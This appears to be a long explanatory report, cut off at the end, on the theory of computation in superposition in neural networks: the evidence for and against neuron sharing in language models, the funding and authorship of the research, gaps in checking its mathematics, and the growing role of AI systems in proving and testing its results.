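- The token isn't the model's only memory. Through attention, later positions can use the internal results of earlier ones, although each such step has to move to a later layer, and there are only about a hundred layers.
- Shallow circuits can be combined into almost any program, just as logic gates can. Good behaviour in each circuit therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the whole, especially on unfamiliar inputs.
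- Models may also learn some deeper general rules. One commenter cited research on how models do arithmetic, but another replied that a well-known circuit for modular arithmetic is itself shallow.
- Circuits may combine well even without reinforcement learning, because they all read from and write to the same residual stream. One commenter cited experiments in which swapping neighbouring layers did little harm.

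The lookup-table picture could be right even if every circuit had its own neurons. Researchers need to count the circuits to find out whether they share neurons.

### Fewer circuits than neurons

Bushnaq observed early on that the layers of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, rarely seemed to contain more simple circuit pieces than neurons. Each layer has 3,072 neurons, for which Adler and Shavit's formula n²/log n gives a limit of about 800,000 functions, with the constant set to 1. The observation suggests that the model stays far below this limit, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem sets only an upper limit.

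Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reaches a similar conclusion after working on the theory's main constructions for small circuits. MLP neurons are those in the ordinary layers that alternate with attention. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in these neurons, and gives four reasons:

- Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. In Linsefors and Bushnaq's own tests, errors stayed small only up to about the point where sharing would begin.
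- The residual stream has much more need for compression. In GPT-2 Small, for example, it has 768 dimensions, but the model's 12 layers contain 36,864 neurons that all write to it.
- Error correction probably costs more than it gains. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, for instance, it takes up half of the network's layers.
- VPD, a parameter decomposition method from the interpretability company Goodfire, finds fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

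This prediction applies to models close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity does not need to share neurons.

The counts could be too low if the decomposition merges circuits or misses rarely used ones, which could share neurons most easily. But methods of this kind can find more parts than there are neurons. Braun and colleagues' method found 100 parts in their network of 50 neurons, although that network turned out not to compute in superposition. The low counts are therefore evidence against heavy sharing, but they don't rule it out.

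### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

In the random constructions, each neuron serves an arbitrary group of features. Researchers had long thought that real neurons did something similar, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to apparently unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons store two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and storing them this way saves no space.

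Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons don't mix unrelated concepts. It treats each neuron as having two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. These percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The essay attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

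In this account, many neurons that seem polysemantic began by detecting one concept and later came to detect related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata also revisits an image model that had provided the best-known example of superposition. One of its circuits seemed to spread a car feature over several unrelated dog neurons, so that later neurons could recover it. According to the essay, no later neuron uses that combination. Cammarata trained improved versions of this model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated features.

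*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, cites two critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) took more detailed measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected blocks, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others, but some really were polysemantic. Given a short description of a neuron, an AI judge could tell text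 that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the share was 12% rather than 7.8% once the count included a block that is always on.

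Linsefors and Bushnaq's theory also predicts sparse activity, because every active neuron lets noise through. But we would expect the same if each neuron had its own task and few tasks were relevant at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that a model's activity can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, but we can't tell from sparsity alone whether neurons are shared between tasks.

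A neuron's output is more informative, because a neuron always writes to the residual stream along the same direction, varying only in strength and sign. In the small network trained on the fourth power of its errors, each neuron served 10 to 12 unrelated features. Whenever one of these features switched the neuron on, the neuron's output also pushed towards the others. If language models worked this way, a single neuron would regularly add several unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once.

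In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for such cases as part of a research programme at Anthropic. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence against arbitrary sharing, at least for concepts strong enough for their method to detect.

They did find neurons that respond to unrelated inputs but add the same concept for each. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the text is about the password cracker John the Ripper, and also when it's about who wrote one of the Gospels. This resembles Linsefors and Bushnaq's suggestion that facts with the same answer could share neurons. Sharing saves neurons, but a neuron with only one output concept isn't evidence of computation in superposition.

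Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. The theory's constructions use several neurons for each function too, but those neurons' other functions are arbitrary.

These findings are stronger evidence against random groups of features sharing a neuron than against sharing in general. A layer could still compute more functions than it has neurons if each neuron served a family of related features and later layers used combinations of neurons to tell those features apart. For example, neurons for "sports car", "red car" and "old car" could together identify many particular cars. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni accepted that in that case the neuron may be the better unit of description. None of the neuron studies counts how many separate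 functions later layers read from such combinations.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) questions the more basic assumption that features are directions. Hewitt trained one vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Neither should happen if a feature is a direction and its strength is the distance along it. However, Hewitt optimised the vectors to have these effects, so the results show how models can respond to artificial changes but don't show how they normally store features. Hewitt also acknowledges that simple linear probes and steering often work well.

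### Why a successful probe isn't enough

A layer with random weights already makes all pairwise ANDs readable. So if we look for computation in superposition by training a probe for an AND, such as "is in French and mentions a dog", the probe's success doesn't show that the model computed this AND for a purpose.

An intervention can test whether the model uses the AND. We take a French text that doesn't mention a dog and change the activations so that the probe's output for the AND becomes true, while the readings of the two separate features stay the same. If later layers use the AND, the model should behave as it does when both features are present. If they don't, the change should have little effect. Finding more ANDs that later layers use in one layer than that layer has neurons would be direct evidence for the theory.

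Interventions also need controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. The random-difference directions in the error-correction study are a control of this kind, because they come from real activations but don't correspond to any one concept.

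### Practical uses so far

According to LessWrong's index page, the theory is meant to improve methods for extracting features. Its clearest practical use so far is to provide small, well-understood networks for testing these methods, including parameter decomposition. The mixing term in Braun and colleagues' network made it unsuitable, but Linsefors and Bushnaq's hand-built circuits and the network trained on the fourth power of its errors are better candidates.

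The theory also implies that if the number of circuits can grow with the number of weights, a decomposition method that allows only one part per neuron could miss most of them. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has about 4.7 million weights. However, the low counts in real models suggest that this risk matters less in practice than it seemed to in 2024.

Parameter decomposition is the method most closely related to the theory, and Bushnaq worked on both. Feature channel coding looks for shared codes directly in the weights, but researchers have demonstrated it only on small networks. The theory doesn't seem to have changed any widely used method for analysing language models.

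The error-correction study suggested a more direct use, finding features by searching for directions with a high exponent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in preliminary experiments, but the search also found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient. Linsefors now doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice.

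Demand for the theory may also be falling. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking models down completely into understandable components. Over the past year, it has shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

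## Who does this work, and who pays for it?

Anthropic researchers ran the 2022 storage experiments, but much smaller groups produced most of the later theory of computation. These groups typically have one to four members, working at AI safety organisations, at universities or on their own. The table lists the author details and support stated in several of the main works since 2024. Affiliations are those at the time of each work, and a dash means unknown.

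| Date | Work | Authors | Affiliation | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* | 3 | Apollo Research, Cadenza Labs, IHES | Apollo Research |
| August 2024 | Hänni and colleagues | 4 | Cadenza Labs and Caltech, Apollo Research; two authors give none | None named |
| 2024 | Adler and Shavit | 2 | MIT and Red Hat | — |
| October 2024 | *Circuits in Superposition* | 2 | Apollo Research | Apollo Research |
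| June 2025 | *Circuits in Superposition 2* | 2 | — | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2025 | *Compressed Computation* | 1 | Independent | — |
| December 2025 | *Rotations in superposition* | 2 | — | Coefficient Giving, Goodfire |
| December 2025 | Bhagat and colleagues | 4 | FAR.AI hosts the paper | None named |
| July 2026 | *Challenge* | 2 | Goodfire (one author) | Coefficient Giving (the other author) |

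Cadenza Labs is a small AI safety research group, and FAR.AI is a nonprofit that does research and runs events in the same field. IHES is a research institute for mathematics and physics near Paris. Red Hat is a software company.

Even one team can have several sources of support. When Mendel, Vaintrob and Hänni published their notes in January 2024, Mendel was a research scientist at Apollo Research, Vaintrob was a postdoc (a researcher on a temporary contract) at IHES, and Hänni was both a contractor at Apollo and a research scientist at Cadenza Labs. They thanked Apollo in the notes for supporting the effort.

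According to the same notes, Mendel and Hänni posed the universal AND task. Vaintrob found the first construction that solves it and the version with squaring neurons. Hänni found the method for a chosen list of ANDs and the first constructions for attention. Mendel led the writing. Nix Goldowsky-Dill wrote an early version of the summary but declined to be a coauthor.

Linsefors did most of the work on *Challenge* (2026), which set the public task of storing random facts in hand-written weights. Bushnaq gave advice, helped with the writing and contributed the separate construction that stores every possible pair.

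### A small circle of authors

LessWrong's index page for the subject lists ten posts from January 2024 to July 2026, written by about a dozen people. Bushnaq co-wrote four and Heimersheim co-wrote three others. Both are thanked for discussions in the January 2024 notes.

Ideas can move quickly in such a small group. Gibson posted the error-free construction for one active circuit two weeks after Linsefors and Bushnaq published their tests with rotating vectors. But the people best able to check a result have often worked on it themselves. Heimersheim, for example, co-wrote the paper that introduced the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, and also co-wrote the paper that showed the network probably didn't compute in superposition.

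Readers' interest seems to have fallen since the first post. On LessWrong, where readers vote posts up or down, the January 2024 notes have 214 points and Bushnaq and Mendel's October 2024 post has 131. The technical posts from 2025 and 2026 have between 22 and 73. The more speculative post about language models as lookup tables has 99 points and 35 comments, the most comments of the ten posts.

### From forum posts to papers

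University researchers joined early, with Adler and Shavit releasing their lower bounds in 2024. Academic-style papers became much more common in 2026. Four groups published mathematical results that year (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng; Ivanitskiy and colleagues; Li and colleagues; and Borobia and colleagues), and Shi and colleagues published a survey. None of these five papers appears on LessWrong's index. Kleinberg is a well-known computer scientist at Cornell who previously worked mostly on algorithms and networks.

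Forum posts haven't become rarer, though. The index lists two from 2024, four from 2025 and four from 2026. Some authors now publish both posts and papers. Two posts from July 2026 announce papers by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, including their study of training on the fourth power of the error.

A paper's format doesn't show who employs its authors. *Compressed Computation* has an abstract, a related work section and an error analysis, like a paper from a university group, but its only author, Adam Newgas, gives the affiliation "Independent".

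The academic papers also build on the forum work. Adler and Shavit took their main task from the lightly edited private notes of January 2024. They call the notes groundbreaking but criticise them for keeping the inputs and outputs out of superposition and for covering only one layer. Borobia and colleagues use Hänni and colleagues' definition of a readable feature and try to explain how their results fit with Adler and Shavit's.

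### Did fellowships produce any of it?

Many people enter AI safety research through short programmes. MATS is a fellowship in which newcomers work with an experienced mentor for a few months. At AI Safety Camp, small teams work on a project, often part-time.

The table lists no fellowship programme as an affiliation or source of support. FAR.AI's page for Bhagat and colleagues' paper names neither a fellowship nor a funder. Three of the paper's authors worked with Heimersheim, who already knew the subject well. That could describe a fellowship project, but it also describes many ordinary collaborations. It is therefore unclear how much of the theory, if any, came out of fellowships.

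### Salaries, grants and university posts

Employers paid for some of the work because they expected to use it. When Bushnaq and Mendel proposed their framework for small circuits, Apollo Research was already trying to recover such circuits from a network's weights. The framework gave some reason to think this recovery was possible. Goodfire, which employed Bushnaq by July 2026, also develops parameter decomposition methods. Researchers with such jobs don't need to apply for a grant for each project, but their theory has to stay useful to the employer.

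Linsefors's work relied on grants. *Circuits in Superposition 2* credits Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety research. *Rotations in superposition* credits Coefficient Giving and Goodfire, and *Challenge* states that Linsefors had a grant from Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so the same philanthropic funder supported all three works.

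None of the three gives the size or length of a grant, so we can't tell from them what a year of this research costs. But a funder did pay for slow theoretical work over several projects, including the repair of an earlier mistake.

At least one call for proposals has named toy models for interpretability, a broader subject that includes computation in superposition. Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety research from February to April 2025, and expected to spend about $40 million across them. Applicants began with a statement of up to 300 words, and typical projects were to last between six months and two years. Anyone proposing work on the theory had to compete with proposals on more immediate problems, such as jailbreaks and models with hidden goals.

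Universities paid for other parts of the work. A postdoc or professor is usually freer than a company employee to choose a topic, and can work on a question with no immediate use. Adler and Shavit's lower bounds, for example, apply to any system with adjustable parameters and don't depend on a particular interpretability method.

"Independent" describes a person's affiliation and doesn't show whether anyone paid for the work. An independent researcher may live on savings, do the research alongside another job, or have a personal grant.

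### Open problems without prize money

The January 2024 notes express the hope that other people will take up their questions. A footnote adds that Hänni and Mendel would like to give microgrants to people who do, and includes a request for potential funders to get in touch. The July 2024 update announces a new coauthor and a paper but doesn't mention any grants.

People worked on the questions anyway. The table pairs some of the open problems in the notes with later works that at least partly addressed them.

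| Open problem in January 2024 | Later work |
|---|---|
| Can a layer remove errors? | Hänni and colleagues, August 2024 |
| Why do the constructions stop at about one operation per parameter? | Adler and Shavit, 2024 |
| Can the theory cover continuous values? | *Circuits in Superposition*, October 2024 |
| How do errors spread through several layers? | *Circuits in Superposition 2*, June 2025 |
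| Do trained networks learn the universal AND task? | *Compressed Computation*, July 2025 |

Three of these five works have an author who wrote the notes or commented on drafts and ideas for them. The problem list also reached outsiders, including an independent researcher and two academics, but this took up to 18 months. Small grants might have brought in more people or sped up the work, but five cases are too few to tell.

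*Challenge* made a similar appeal in July 2026. It gives newcomers more help than a list of problems does, because it includes a fixed network design, a way to generate the data, code for the researchers' own solution and four ways to score an entry. Entrants can aim for 90% or 100% accuracy, and can write all the weights by hand or only the input weights. The post mentions no prize. Two people had already contributed by suggesting that the network give equal attention to both symbols. With this simpler design, the network learned more facts than it did when it had to learn where to attend, apparently because it was easier to train.

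### Little computing power, a lot of time

Toy models are cheap to run. Newgas trained all the networks in *Compressed Computation* on one machine with an inexpensive graphics processor. The standard network had about ten million weights, nearly all of them in the readout because the experiment gave each ordered pair of inputs its own output. A language model with 9 billion parameters is about 900 times as large.

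Some projects need many training runs, but of very small networks. For *Challenge*, Linsefors and Bushnaq tested all 54 combinations of settings for a small transformer. They used binary search to find the largest number of facts each version could learn. At every step they trained 11 copies from different starting weights, and they ran each search four times under each of three definitions of success. If a search took about ten steps, this adds up to roughly 70,000 training runs, but no network had to learn more than 1,024 facts.

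Experiments on real language models cost more, but a small team can afford some of them. The largest model in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's error-correction study has about 9 billion parameters, which take up 18 gigabytes at 16 bits each and fit on one high-end consumer graphics card.

The main cost is therefore people's time. The January 2024 notes cover about four months of work by three people, or up to one person-year if all three worked on them full time. Linsefors and Bushnaq published their repaired construction in June 2025 and promised a version in code, which took until December because the simple rotation circuits broke assumptions that had seemed harmless on paper.

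Promising ideas can also go untested for a long time. In the discussion below the January 2024 notes, one author suggested training networks on a higher power of the error than the square, because this is closer to the theory's requirement that every individual error be small. The same author reported that giving extra weight to the outputs that should be 1 also helped. Newgas published a study with weighted errors in July 2025. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim published their results on the fourth power in July 2026, two and a half years after the notes.

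### Who checks the mathematics?

The January 2024 notes give several reasons for publishing unfinished work. One was to get feedback, so that the researchers would be less likely to spend a lot of time on nonsense. The notes list 24 people who helped with discussions and comments.

One reader on the forum asked how the authors had set the connection probability in an experiment with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, since their formula log²m/√n gives 2.12 there, and a probability can't exceed 1. The authors replied that this experiment used normally distributed random weights instead, and that they had designed their constructions for very wide networks. Another reader was most interested in whether random layers already compute the ANDs. One of the authors replied by outlining an argument by Hänni that they do. Hänni and colleagues published this result as a theorem later that year.

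But such comments are not a check of every step. Bushnaq and Mendel's post of October 2024 contained a mistake about how errors grow over several layers, and their discussions with the people they thanked didn't prevent it. Linsefors found the mistake and worked with Bushnaq to fix it. They published the corrected version on 30 June 2025, eight and a half months after the original. A warning at the top of the original post followed on 12 August.

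The repair itself left out an assumption that the researchers stated only in *Rotations in superposition*, so it took 14 months to get from the first version to one they had tested in code. LessWrong's index lists no comments on the repaired version, which is a 22-minute read by the site's estimate and consists largely of calculations that someone should check.

The authors handled the mistake well. They described it plainly in the new post, put "Now with Less Wrong Math" in its title and linked to it from the old one. The main conclusion still held, but anyone who relied on the calculation for several layers before the correction would have been misled. A few weeks of review by another mathematician before publication, or an earlier test in code, would probably have exposed the problem.

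Formal publication doesn't always provide this check either. The main text of Hänni and colleagues' workshop paper only sketches the proofs, and an appendix gives more rigorous versions. Workshop reviewers usually have little time for each paper and often don't read long appendices. Full conferences are stricter but can be slow, and Adler and Shavit's paper took about two years to reach one.

Small teams can also miss related work that a colleague in a neighbouring field might have known about. Linsefors and Bushnaq found the construction in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* just before they published *Challenge*. They wrote that they would probably have included a version of it had they found it earlier.

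Checking someone else's experiments takes work from both the author and the reader. Linsefors cleaned up the one file that contains the hand-written rule, but described the rest of the code as a mess and advised against reading it. The post also reports that one of its controls partly failed. The researchers had fixed the random seed so that trained and hand-written networks would store the same facts, but the same seed gave different facts on different types of processor. This probably makes little difference, since all the facts are random, but a reader would have had trouble discovering it without the post's footnotes.

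## Which mathematics does the work need, and how much of it can AI do?

Most of the theory uses undergraduate probability, linear algebra and combinatorics, though the 2026 papers on exact widths also use graduate topics. The table lists the main tools and where students usually learn them.

| Tool | Use in the theory | Usual course |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's and Chernoff's inequalities | Show that random connections work for every pair and every input | Undergraduate probability |
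| Rank of a matrix | Limits what linear readouts can recover | Undergraduate linear algebra |
| Combinatorial designs | Give circuits sets of neurons that barely overlap | Undergraduate combinatorics |
| Counting arguments | Set a minimum number of parameters or dimensions | Theoretical computer science |
| Random codes and compressed sensing | Describe how few dimensions can store sparse features | Graduate courses |
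| Extreme-value theory | Gives the width at which the worst reading stops causing errors | Graduate courses |

A mathematics graduate can follow most of the constructions with the first three tools. Most proofs use the same argument as the one for the universal AND task, which shows that if the connections are chosen at random, the chance of any failure is below 1, so some choice of connections must work.

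Recognising a familiar tool doesn't always solve the problem. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* found that its task resembled standard ways of breaking a matrix into simpler ones, but the resemblance didn't fully explain how the trained network stored its table.

### Tools beyond a first degree

Extreme-value theory describes the largest or smallest of many random values, which matters here because one bad reading is enough to make a layer fail. Li and colleagues use it to calculate how wide a layer must be to reach a chosen success rate. With 1,024 active features out of about a trillion, getting every pairwise AND right takes about 273,000 dimensions for a 15% success rate, about 353,000 for 90%, and about 492,000 for 99.9%. Simulated layers did slightly better than these figures.

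The same paper also uses coding theory, the study of how to send messages over noisy channels. Its simulations needed little compute because they used a simple distribution already known from research on one family of codes. Compressed sensing provides a benchmark in the Lasso, a standard method that solves for all the features together. To identify k active features out of k⁴, the Lasso needs about 8k ln k dimensions, compared with 18k ln k for a threshold on each reading.

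Counting arguments can give limits that hold for any way of storing features. The threshold unit for each AND sets a flat boundary in the n-dimensional space of stored vectors, and N boundaries divide that space into at most about Nⁿ/n! regions. Any two sets of active features must lie in different regions, because some of their ANDs differ. A million features form 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and about 2.8 × 10⁵³ sets of ten. Four dimensions give at most about 2.6 × 10⁴⁵ regions, which is too few for that many sets, so any code needs at least five dimensions. Li and colleagues use this kind of argument to show that the number of dimensions must grow at least in proportion to k when k is very small compared with m. Their polynomial code, which would store 20 numbers here, is therefore within a constant factor of the minimum.

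### Skills outside mathematics

Researchers also need to write test code, and mathematics can make the tests much faster. A million features have 5 × 10¹¹ pairwise ANDs, too many to check one by one on every input. But suppose every readout adds two feature readings and compares the sum with the same threshold. Li and colleagues point out that a program then has to check only three sums:

- The two lowest active readings must add up to more than the threshold.
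- The highest active and highest inactive readings must not.
- The two highest inactive readings must not.

If all three conditions hold, every AND is correct. The check works for any stored vector and any reading directions, so we could also use it to test whether a trained network fails in the way the theory predicts.

Another skill is designing an experiment that can show the effect in question. Linsefors trained single-layer networks to see whether each circuit would use only a few neurons, as the error calculation suggests, and found that the circuits didn't. But the worst errors first appear in layer 2, so training a single layer on clean inputs does little to make it suppress noise. When Linsefors added noise to the inputs to imitate a later layer, the circuits did connect to few neurons. These results were preliminary, and the networks were trained on squared error, which doesn't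 reward keeping circuits apart.

Choosing the task may be harder than solving it. In the comments on *Ping pong computation in superposition*, Gibson says that picking a well-defined task and optimising constructions for it is fruitful, but that good tasks are hard to find. A well-defined task can also lack a clear purpose. A reader of the July 2026 memorisation challenge asked whether its aim was to add facts to a network, remove them cleanly, or find where the network stores them. One of the researchers answered that all three would be good, but that finding where facts are stored mattered most. A rule that stores many facts in an unnatural way would do little to help with that.

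### Packing sets of neurons

In Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction, each circuit has a set of S neurons, and any two sets may share at most one neuron. For 250 neurons and S = 6, their method based on prime numbers finds 557 sets, while the upper limit is 2,075. They invited readers to find a method that gets closer to that limit.

A textbook method from design theory gets much closer. We arrange 246 of the neurons in six rows of 41, with rows numbered 0 to 5 and columns 0 to 40. For each pair of whole numbers a and b from 0 to 40, we form a set by taking the neuron in column ai + b from each row i, wrapping around to column 0 after column 40. This gives 41² = 1,681 sets.

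Two sets with the same a share no neurons. Two sets with different values of a share a neuron in at most one row, because 41 is prime and the equation ai + b = a′i + b′ has only one solution for i. Each neuron belongs to exactly 41 sets, so the load is spread evenly.

Making room for more circuits wouldn't help much, since 557 circuits already produced too much noise in the tests, but the same method can also give each circuit neuron more copies. Ten rows of 25 neurons provide 625 sets of ten. (Since 25 isn't prime, the arithmetic has to use the finite field with 25 elements.) With ten copies, if an inactive circuit overlapped with two active ones, its on-indicator would be 1/5 instead of 1/3, low enough for the step function to remove. But 40% of pairs of circuits would overlap instead of 14%, so it would take a test to find out whether the total error falls.

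### Two active circuits without errors

Gibson's error-free network is harder to extend to more than one active circuit, because data from two active circuits can enter the same block of neurons and mix. The original network fits 16,384 circuits of width 8 into layers of 1,159 neurons. Gibson compares such networks with a simple parameter count, which would allow about 21,000 very deep circuits in layers of this size, so there is little room for improvement with one active circuit.

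One possible solution uses several copies of the network. We give each circuit a different 14-digit binary number. For each digit, we build one network for the circuits with a 0 in that position and another for those with a 1. Any two circuits differ in at least one digit, so that digit's two networks separate them. Extra neurons count the active circuits in each network and switch off every network except the two for the first digit where neither has more than one active circuit. The networks that are switched off output exactly 0.

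The 28 networks need about 23,000 neurons per layer by Gibson's formula. That is far fewer than the 131,072 needed to give every circuit its own neurons, but 20 times the number needed when only one circuit is active. The open problem is to reduce this number and to handle three or more active circuits. Progress would be easy to measure, because a scheme has a definite width and either makes errors or doesn't.

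### Circuits that use each other's results

The hardest of the three problems is developing a capacity theory for circuits that feed one another. A rough count suggests that the connections take much less information than the weights when the circuits are fairly large. Suppose there are 10,000 circuits of width 10, and each circuit's ten inputs can come from any of the 100,000 circuit neurons in the previous layer. Specifying those inputs takes about 166 bits per circuit, while the circuit's 100 weights take 1,600 bits at 16 bits each. For single ANDs, the connections account for nearly all the information, as Adler and Shavit's bound shows.

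Noise is harder to handle. Suppose two circuits each pass on a result that is off by 0.1, and a third adds their outputs. If both errors come from the same earlier result, the total error is 0.2, whereas independent errors would typically give 0.14. Li and colleagues list a similar question among their open problems. When a second layer of ANDs reads the outputs of the first, the errors in its inputs are correlated because they all depend on the same few extreme readings.

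The theory also has to explain why the number of active circuits stays small from layer to layer. If every active circuit switched on two others, two active circuits would become 64 after five layers. A researcher would first have to define a circuit, because a chain of small circuits can count as one large circuit, and a theorem can't settle which definition is most useful for understanding language models.

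### What AI has done in this research

In 2025, Linsefors got the upper bound on the number of neuron sets, and its proof, from the free version of ChatGPT. Linsefors found ChatGPT very good at locating known theorems. Claude's own attempt to derive the same bound was mostly nonsense.

ChatGPT linked the bound to the Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem, which is about sets that must overlap. The proof was correct, but this kind of problem is usually called a packing, and searching for that term would probably have led to the method with rows and columns. Someone who had taken a combinatorics course might have noticed this.

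By July 2026, AI was doing larger parts of the work. For the memorisation challenge, Claude Code wrote the program that assigns overlapping sets of neurons to labels. The researchers checked that its output looked good and saw no reason the exact method should matter.

The agents' results on the challenge itself were more impressive. Within days of its publication, one of its authors and Dan Braun gave agents the post as a prompt. The agents found hand-coded rules that stored about as many facts as trained networks, and sometimes slightly more, closing the 9.7-fold gap left by the researchers' own rule.

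One reader spent three days on a variant in which neurons multiply two weighted sums, and found a formula for the weights but couldn't transfer it back to ReLU neurons. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) reports that Garcia and colleagues' layers, built for a different memorisation task, were 10 to 10,000 times as efficient as an earlier family of constructions, but that trained layers were still 6 to 10 times as efficient as theirs.

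The challenge's author then gave the agents a less precise goal, to find rules whose weights and activations also look like those of trained networks. The author had worried that this was too vague but reported signs of progress, and planned to post the solutions after further checks. LessWrong's index, which runs to July 2026, includes no such post. The details of the solutions matter because the challenge was meant to test understanding, and a high-scoring rule is useful for interpretability only if people can learn from it what to look for in a trained network.

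In October 2026, Li and colleagues described a more limited role for AI. They developed the original ideas and wrote the first draft themselves, then used AI to check arguments, fill in routine proof steps, help with code and polish the language.

### What AI can prove elsewhere

AI's results in neighbouring fields suggest that it could do much more of this mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) counts the release among the biggest events in the history of mathematics. One result proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to approximate even slightly better than standard methods do. Another shows that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

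Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, could not read the paper without AI help. Its proof uses a strange new code and a test of how that code responds to noise. Codes that tolerate noise are also central to computation in superposition, so an AI system that can invent such a code for a famous conjecture could probably make progress on packing neurons or on error-free circuits.

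On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem states that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. Researchers had worked on the problem since the late 1970s. A capacity limit for one particular system of circuits, rather than a whole family, would be a similar kind of result.

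Computer-checked proofs would also help because few people in this field check long calculations. A formal check of Bushnaq and Mendel's 2024 argument would have exposed the mistake about errors over several layers. But it wouldn't have shown that the rotation circuits violated a later assumption about uncorrelated weights. The theorem didn't match the network it was supposed to describe, and the researchers discovered this by building the network.

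### Will people still choose the questions?

Two sets of tests from late 2026 suggest that AI is weaker at judging research than at carrying it out.

*rTaste* (2026) gave models a new paper and asked for five inexpensive follow-up experiments. On average, about three in five proposals from the four larger models met its standard, compared with about one in five from two smaller models. The models were worse at judging their own proposals, and a simulated research team did no better on average than a single agent.

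*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding the general directions people later pursued than at turning them into concrete approaches. The test uses the community's choices as the standard, so a good idea that nobody pursued gets no credit. It also covered areas such as code generation and machine learning systems, where the problems differ from those in this theory.

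Mathematicians have reacted to AI in different ways. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports grief, anger and a search for new ideas. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that people should now treat deciding which questions matter as central to their job. AI can help explore the options, but it can't decide what matters to people. Moshkovitz thinks the future could be "heavenly" for mathematicians with creative ideas, with AI helping to check and carry out those ideas.

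The memorisation challenge fits this view, since agents made rapid progress once the researchers had chosen the network, the data and the scoring.

However, Braverman's argument applies less well here than in pure mathematics. People value many theorems for their own sake, but this theory is mainly meant to explain what trained networks do. Once people have chosen that goal, which toy model helps most is partly an empirical question, and AI could become better than people at answering it. AI's weakness at judging research may therefore be temporary.

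The speed of recent progress supports this. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), Aaronson says he has to add major new AI theorems to a talk every time he gives it, and jokes that a six-week-old version is from "ancient times". In this field, Claude failed to derive a simple bound little more than a year before the agents succeeded on the challenge.

But AI's judgement still lags behind its ability to prove theorems. *IdeaTaste* reported the shortfall in November 2026, the month after OpenAI released its 372 results. For now, a newcomer can probably contribute more by defining good problems and testing whether they resemble real networks than by only working out proofs, though it is unclear how long this advantage will last.

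## Does the work lead to a stable position?

Three people who helped develop the theory have moved into established jobs at a funder, an interpretability company and an AI lab. None of these jobs seems to consist mainly of work on it, and Linsefors, who has worked on the theory most steadily since 2025, has no employer.

### Where the authors work now

Fourteen people wrote the nine main works on the theory from 2024 and 2025. Public records give a clear picture of only four of them in 2026.

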